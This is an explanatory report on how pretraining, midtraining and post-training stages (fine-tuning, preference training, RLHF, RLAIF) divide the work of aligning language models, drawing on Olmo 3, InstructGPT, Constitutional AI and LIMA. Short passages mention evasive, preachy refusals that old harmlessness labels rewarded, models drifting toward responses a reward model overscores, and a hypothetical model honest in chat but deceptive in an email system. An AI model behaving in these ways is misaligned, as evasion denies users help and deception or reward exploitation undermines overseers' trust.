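# How Pretraining and Post-Training Share the Work of Aligning Language Models

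## The stages of training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software generates text by picking one of these pieces, adding it to the passage and running the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

Developers train language models in two main steps. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer trains the same network further on examples and judgements of good responses to produce an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers have mostly done alignment, the work of making a model behave safely and as its developer intends, during post-training. Researchers have since tried to move part of this work into pretraining, and whether that helps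 depends on what each step does to the model.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains. Write a document as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. The next-token loss is

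$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how badly the model predicted one token from the tokens before it. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the term for "Paris" is about 0.1. With a probability of 0.01, it would be about 4.6. Training repeatedly computes how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, working through the whole body of text.

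Pretraining needs no labels because the text already contains the answers. Before a spam filter can be trained, somebody must mark thousands of messages as spam or not spam. A language model instead learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the token that actually comes next is the correct answer, so a trillion tokens of text provide a trillion exercises without any annotator. The drawback is that the loss has no term for truth, helpfulness or safety. If a false or cruel sentence comes next in the document, the model is trained to predict it.

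### Pretraining and midtraining

Developers often pretrain on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and gather 10 to 20 times as much text as they use, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Few companies disclose what their pretraining text contains. Dolma, an open collection, has three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Such collections typically also include code, academic papers, books and encyclopedias.

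Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no fixed role as an assistant. Lambert compares a base model with a post-trained one using the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush," and moved on to John McCain, a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B is the same base model after post-training by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. It produced the sentence "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named the right president, but they differ in the kind of text they produce after a prompt.

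Base models can stray much further than that. For the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), staff asked Ministral-3-8B Base, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, to list three causes of World War I. It produced a fragment of a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013, but no causes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an older example from OpenAI's GPT. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

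Between the main pretraining run and post-training, many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses the same next-token loss but selected or synthetic text. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. Their midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage added less than 2% to the number of tokens, yet the average score on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A further short stage on long documents then increased the amount of text the model can take in at once. The result is still a base model, but it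 has been trained much more on the tasks its developer cares about.

### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are example conversations, each with a prompt and a response of the desired kind. The model is again trained on the next-token loss, now computed on the tokens of the response. The choice of text makes the training supervised, since a person or a model has to produce a good response first. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, other language models generated most of the responses. Many came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the team filtered them, for instance by running test cases on code. The resulting model treats a prompt as a request and responds to it.

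Preference training uses prompts with two or more responses and a judgement of which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on judged pairs of responses without a separate reward model. People originally made the judgements, though Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI.

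The Olmo team created preference data for its Think model without using a judge. For each prompt, it took one response from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a weaker model in the same family with 0.6 billion, and labelled the first as better. Further fine-tuning on the stronger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' responses improved it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7. Preference training began as a way to match human taste, but it can also improve a model's mathematical ability.

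Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses prompts and a way to check the result, without any written responses. The model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check gives each a reward. In mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues compare the final answer with a reference answer and give 1 or 0, and in programming they run the code against tests. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, they have another language model grade the response. Their algorithm then subtracts the average reward for all attempts at the same prompt from each attempt's reward. Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from, and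 the team discards the group.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's success rate more than its style. Between the end of preference training and the longest reinforcement-learning run, Olmo's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.7 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1. Its score on safety tests also rose, from 65.3 to 83.6, even though the reinforcement-learning data have no safety category. A model's behavior can evidently shift in a stage that its developers designed for something else.

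### How large the stages are

The following figures are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and its successor, Olmo 3.1. GPUs are the processors used for this training, and GPU-days are the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days they ran.

| Stage | Data | GPUs and time | GPU-days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 40,700 |
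| Midtraining | two runs of 100 billion tokens | 1,024 for 1.5 days | 1,500 |
| Long-document stage | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 for 1 day | 1,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 examples | 1,024 for 1.5 days, in four trial runs | 1,500 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs | 64 per trial run, 18 hours | 48 or more |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 | 104,869 prompts | 224 for 5 days | 1,100 |
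| Reinforcement learning, extension to Olmo 3.1 | same prompts | 224 for 21 more days | 4,700 |

Pretraining is much larger than the other stages of training, but how much larger depends on whether it is measured in tokens or GPU-days. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. In GPU-days, the two reinforcement-learning runs alone come to about a seventh of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on even a hundred thousand prompts takes a lot of computing because the model has to write its attempts before they can be scored. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the team used about five times as much computing to generate them as to train the model on them.

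Safety prompts make up just under 4% of the fine-tuning examples and 6% of the preference pairs. Even a small share can have a large effect. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which mixing 500 safety examples into a large fine-tuning set substantially reduced a model's harmful output.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

Olmo is a modest project by industry standards. Its pretraining took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is the formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Anthropic's chief science officer has put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That upper limit is about a hundred times Olmo's pretraining figure, and it is a total that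 doesn't list reinforcement learning separately.

In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that laboratories still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, but reinforcement learning was already having large effects. The firm's later *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. OpenAI's own measurements fit this account. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

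The clearest figures on compute come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. For its model Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. Some of that training may not be reinforcement learning, since Cursor began its training of the previous version, built on the same Kimi model, with additional next-token training on code.

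These are specialised coding models, and Cursor did not have to pay for pretraining Kimi. A laboratory that pays for both steps faces a different trade-off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for small models that play chess, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Scaling reinforcement learning also has a practical limit. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100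 times more compute when the model answers. He concludes that the recent growth in reinforcement learning was possible only because it started from a very low base.

Nobody outside the largest laboratories knows how they now split resources between pretraining and post-training, and Cursor's 85% is a poor guide. But post-training is no longer a small final step. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources that complete post-training now requires with those pretraining required at the start of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach for most researchers. This matters for alignment because the part of training that has grown rewards results, and a passed test doesn't show how the model passed it.

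### What "aligned" means, and where post-training begins

Jurafsky and Martin define model alignment as adjusting models to human needs so that they are helpful and not harmful, and they count all instruction tuning as part of it. This report uses a stricter definition, which is more useful for comparing stages of training. An aligned model behaves as its developer has said it should, often in a published document called a model spec or constitution. It is also safe, which is a separate condition because a developer's instructions can be careless. It must also behave well in situations unlike those in its training. A model that is honest in a chat window but deceptive when it operates a company's email system is not aligned. By this definition, much of post-training is not alignment work. For example, reinforcement learning on competition mathematics makes a model more capable, but it may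 improve the model's conduct, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

The border between midtraining and post-training is harder to draw. The training objective doesn't separate them, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. The type of data doesn't either, now that the Olmo team includes instructions and reasoning in its midtraining mix. The amount of data also varies too widely to mark the border. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts every stage between the first pretraining run and post-training as midtraining, which gives 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 but 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face. Separate stages may not be necessary. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared staged training with one unified procedure, starting from the same pretraining. The unified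 procedure did better at small and large budgets, while staged training remained competitive at intermediate budgets on tasks like those in training.

The disagreement matters for alignment because several developers and research groups now train models on documents about how an AI should behave, after the main pretraining run and before any reinforcement learning. Some people call this late midtraining, and others call it the first step of post-training. If a company doesn't release a base model, outsiders can't use one to tell where post-training begins. Below, midtraining means next-token training on selected or synthetic text after the main run and before the stage devoted to example conversations. The base model is the model just before that stage, and post-training is everything from that stage on. Training on documents about how an AI should behave therefore counts as midtraining when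 it comes before the conversation stage, even if the developer calls it fine-tuning.

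## Why human judgement enters after pretraining

When pretraining ends, no person has yet judged anything the model writes. Developers could bring human judgement in earlier by paying people to grade the pretraining text, but four reasons are usually given for waiting. People can label only a tiny fraction of that text. A pretrained model needs few labels. Comparisons between responses are most useful when the responses come from the model being trained, so that model must already be able to write. And when the rules change, a developer can repeat a short final stage far more easily than a long first one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, provides figures for all four. Since then, language models have taken over much of the labelling, and parts of the argument have weakened.

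### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a person can read and grade 500 tokens a minute, which is faster than most people read. Grading a trillion tokens would take two billion minutes, or about 33 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly 17,000 person-years, and at $15 an hour it would cost $500 million. Olmo 3's main pretraining run went through 5.5 trillion tokens in a little over six weeks, and grading them all would take about 92,000 person-years.

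These figures assume that somebody reads every document. A developer could instead have people grade a sample and then train a classifier to grade the rest, so cost alone doesn't keep human judgement out of pretraining. A second difficulty is that a grade on a web page records whether the page is accurate or offensive, but not how an assistant should answer a question on the same topic. Most web pages don't contain an assistant. People who label responses judge the assistant's behaviour directly, so a developer who can afford 50,000 labels has good reason to use them on responses.

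### How few labels InstructGPT needed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and assembled three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | wrote a response to each prompt |
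| Reward model | about 33,000 | ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing; the reward model scored the responses |

Ranking makes good use of a contractor's time because a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain at least about 200,000 comparisons. The written responses are short, averaging 38 tokens on the contractors' own prompts and 88 on prompts from customers. Together they come to about 620,000 tokens, including those held back for validation, which is roughly the length of five novels.

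The later stages also needed little computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining.

Even so, the contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

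The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because the prompts came from customers who were already using earlier versions of it. But the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. More importantly, people can prefer a model's answers even if the model is no more capable or truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax.

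A few tens of thousands of prompts were enough to teach InstructGPT to follow instructions, and the labels had effects well beyond the examples. About 96% of the data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. But it had mostly learned to do as the user asks, which didn't make it safe. The contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. When a prompt told the model to be as biased as possible, its output was more toxic than that of a GPT-3 model of equal size.

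Later developers have used much more data. Lambert puts the instruction data at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3 two years later. A million examples is still tiny compared with the pretraining data, but it is more than a team of 40 could easily write. For Olmo 3, other language models generated most of the responses.

### Why comparisons need a model that can already write

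An untrained network produces random tokens, and nobody can say which of two random strings is the more helpful answer. The network therefore needs some pretraining before people can usefully compare its outputs. These comparisons are worth collecting because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

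The responses should also come from the model in training, for a reason that lies in how RLHF works. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

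$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards responses unlike any that people had compared. The reward model's scores for those responses are little better than guesses, and training would push the model towards responses whose scores were too high.

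The penalty limits this problem, and fresh comparisons on the current model's responses reduce it further. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can indefinitely repeat the process of collecting comparisons on the best model so far, then training a new reward model and a new language model. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the fine-tuned models, and a smaller share came from models trained with reinforcement learning. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert describes a typical small contract today, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches of comparisons over six weeks for about $500,000. If the developer isn't ready to train on each batch as it arrives, the data go stale.

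OpenAI needed an existing model even to collect the prompts for InstructGPT. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors first had to write some. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on these, released it as a beta in early 2021 and collected the prompts customers sent it. About 80% of the prompts for the reward model came from customers.

A competent model must therefore exist, but it doesn't have to be the one in training. The Olmo team improved its model with pairs in which both responses came from other models. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, had earlier taken a similar shortcut, labelling pairs on the assumption that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually gives the better response. The assumption was often wrong, and the errors made training unstable. They had to filter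 the pairs with simple rules and a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which left about 13,000 comparisons. In a human evaluation, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat Alpaca, a model of the same size trained on InstructGPT's outputs, 55% of the time.

Comparisons on a model's own responses are thus the best kind for RLHF, but other kinds can work. Lambert also limits the rule to preference data, since developers train the base model directly on example conversations, and it has no assistant responses of its own to compare. In 2022 OpenAI had no better model to supply responses or judgements. Developers now have many, so the need for a competent model no longer determines when judgements can enter the next model's training.

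### Repeating the last stage when the rules change

Developers change their minds about what a model should do, and post-training lets them update it without repeating pretraining. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies with models in use rarely run RLHF only once, and they keep updating their preference data, safety policies and reward models. During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked contractors whether responses were potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. If OpenAI had built such a rule into pretraining, each revision would have taken another 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute.

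However, repeating a stage takes much more work if the old labels no longer fit the new rules. Anthropic's contractors had been choosing the more harmless of two responses, which often rewarded the model for dodging the question. When the company later wanted a model that would explain its objections, those labels still favoured evasion. One reason *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives for its method is that it avoids collecting new human labels each time a model's objective changes.

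Reinforcement learning can now take a much larger share of the total computing than it did for InstructGPT. If a developer revises preference data used before a long reinforcement-learning run, it must repeat the run or add a correction afterwards. A correction can still be quick, since a trial run of Olmo's preference training took less than a day, but some developers can no longer easily repeat the whole of post-training.

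### Language models as labellers

Constitutional AI removed human labels for harm from the training data. Bai and colleagues began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. The model criticised each of its responses using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the response. It did this four times per prompt. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten responses, together with ordinary helpful ones.

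Next came the comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model received them as a multiple-choice question together with one of 16 principles for comparing responses. One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If the judging model assigned option A a probability $p_A$ and option B a probability $p_B$, the label for A was

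$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a label of 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 1 or 0, because the judge's probabilities were a fairly accurate guide to how often it was right. The team mixed the 182,831 model-written comparisons on harm with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in RLHF. In this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's preferences replace a person's in the equation for the reward model.

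Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of that advantage came from a change in the rules, because the crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was a better judge than people would have been with the same instructions. A developer can easily change the rules when they are a short list. After too much training, some models became preachy and told users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so the team rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and responses seemed to improve.

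The price of a model's label has fallen since 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated it at $0.06, against $0.67 for a human label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) put it at about $0.01 for a comparison on helpfulness, including the cost of generating the conversation, and a human label at $1.30. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

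Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one or the other, using SFT and DPO, and measured how often a judge model preferred the responses to reference answers. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, and further spending did little or made the results worse. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model won 87.6% of comparisons at its best synthetic-data budget but 79.4% at $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, had little effect at $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarising text, human data still trailed synthetic data at that price. One model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples and recovered only after about 6,000.

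Mixing human and synthetic data didn't improve results. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarisation, mixtures costing $13,000 won 52 to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had similarly found that a model trained on both kinds of feedback beat one trained on human feedback alone in only 46 to 48% of comparisons.

For a small team, then, synthetic data is the obvious first purchase. The experiment is less informative about the largest developers. Human data was still improving the models at the largest budget tested for helpfulness, and Lambert's small contract of $500,000 is nearly 40 times that budget. The synthetic data all came from one small generator and one judge, which probably explains why it stopped helping so early. The final scores also came from a model, so they could favour qualities that models rate more highly than people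 do. As a check, two members of Banerjee's team judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, the judge's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

Automatic checks have replaced other human labels in mathematics and programming, where a developer no longer has to ask anyone which response is better. Judge models have been weak in this area. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that simple AI labelling was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Automatic checks also work for instructions like starting every sentence with the letter g, but not for tact or honesty, where no simple test can settle whether a response is good.

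The leading developers have not made public how much human data they still use. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Apart from preferences, he sees two main uses for human data: supplying prompts, which determine the range of topics a model trains on, and creating tasks that are hard even for the best models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor for quality.

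Using language models to label pretraining data is now affordable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short reflections on 51.4 million pretraining documents, which averaged about 1,000 tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 person-years, to read them. The model took about 13,000 GPU-hours, or less than four days on 160 GPUs. The cost of labels was once a strong reason to keep judgements out of pretraining, but it now applies only to labels that people make.

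### Errors in model-written labels

A judge model's mistakes can't be separated from what other models learn from it. Minder and colleagues selected harmful documents with an automatic classifier that scored each one from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 then re-examined 975 documents with the top score, confirming only 2.7% as severe and rating 61% as benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets and computer code. This check also relied on a model's judgement, and because it covered only documents the classifier had flagged, it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

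The written reflections had more human oversight, but still little for 51.4 million documents. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of sample reflections and used them to tune a judge model's instructions. The judge then helped to choose and instruct the model that wrote the rest. Tuning raised the judge's agreement with the reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge still disagreed with people on about one accept-or-reject decision in five.

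Human labels are unreliable too. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the company collected only one label for most comparisons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most of the major RLHF papers. Some data presented as human preferences is also a poor guide to what people want from an assistant. One of the datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse.

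Combining judgements from several people can reduce error more than asking one model repeatedly, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. If five people each misjudge a quarter of comparisons independently, their majority is wrong only about a tenth of the time. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes from their labelling model on every pair. On helpfulness, 92% of the votes matched the majority, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right. People also share some biases, such as a liking for flattery and long answers, and adding more labellers won't remove those.

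People also still have to write the standard that a judge model applies. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they think a wider group should redevelop them. They drew one of 16 principles at random for each of 182,831 comparisons, so each principle determined about 11,000 labels. A careless contractor spoils only his own comparisons, whereas a badly worded principle can distort thousands. People can at least read and argue about a short list of principles, which nobody can usefully do with 100,000 separate judgements. But reading the principles doesn't show how a model will apply them. Bai and colleagues still collected more than 18,000 comparisons from people to find out how their models behaved.

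## What post-training changes in a pretrained model

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with only about 620,000 tokens of written examples and 33,000 rankings. That is too little text to teach a model French, history or programming, so most of InstructGPT's knowledge must have come from pretraining. Many researchers go further and hold that a pretrained model can already produce almost any response a developer might want, and that post-training only makes some responses more likely than others. If they are right, the pretraining text limits what kind of assistant post-training can produce.

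### How a reward changes the base model's probabilities

For RLHF, the selection account follows from a short calculation with the objective introduced earlier, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For simplicity, let the starting model be the base model, written $\pi_0$. Then the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

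Here $x$ is a complete response to a fixed prompt and $r(x)$ is its reward. The model in training produces $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, and the base model with probability $\pi_0(x)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far these two sets of probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ again sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

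$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which also appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective and the terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

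$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $J$ is highest at $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a base model has three possible responses to a prompt, and $\beta = 0.5$:

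| Response | Base probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.14 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.60 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

The products add up to $Z \approx 3.39$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the last column. C has the highest reward and becomes 16 times as likely, but B ends up most likely because it started 29 times as likely as C.

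The best model under the RLHF objective gives the same probabilities as the base model with a filter on its drafts, so a developer could get them without further training. The base model would write drafts, and the filter would keep each one with probability $\exp((r-2)/\beta)$, which is 100% for C, 13.5% for B and 1.8% for A. The kept drafts would follow the last column exactly, but the base model would have to write about 16 drafts for each one kept.

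A fourth response, D, with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 2, like C's, would reach a probability of only about 16 in a billion. To become as likely as A, B and C together, D would need a reward $r$ that satisfies $10^{-9} \times \exp(r/0.5) = 3.39$, which is about 11. Without D, C would need a reward of only about 2.8 to match A and B combined. Each tenfold drop in base probability raises the reward needed to reach a given probability by $\beta \ln 10$, or about 1.15 here. A response with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

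### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum, but a training run may optimize a different objective or stop before reaching the optimum. The developer also chooses $\beta$, and a small value removes most of the barrier that D faced. If D is the only correct response, and a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, D could reach a probability of one half at $\beta \approx 0.05$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left the penalty out of their main training runs and tried $\beta = 0.001$ in one comparison. At that value the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty imposes no practical limit.

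Sampling then limits reinforcement learning, which rewards only the responses that the model writes. A run with eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts produces 800,000 responses, so a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum is a model that produces only the highest-scoring response, or a few that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, developers stop training long before that point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from where it began.

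The formula also treats each response separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding one response changes the probability of others, including responses to prompts that never appeared in training. Developers rely on this generalisation, which the formula can't predict.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum because it pulls the model towards the distribution of the training examples (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Its loss has no term that keeps the model near $\pi_0$, so a response the base model would almost never write can become likely if the examples contain it often enough. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether post-training as a whole only selects among behaviours the base model already has.

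### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the selection account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed in work on supervised fine-tuning. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align the model.

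LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200. They used no preference training. On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's response as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though its training examples contained none, and adding 30 such dialogues to the training data made it much better at this.

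These results show that a pretrained model can become a passable assistant from few training examples, but they show less about whether it will behave safely. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. By this report's definition of alignment, LIMA had learned an assistant's manner more than its values.

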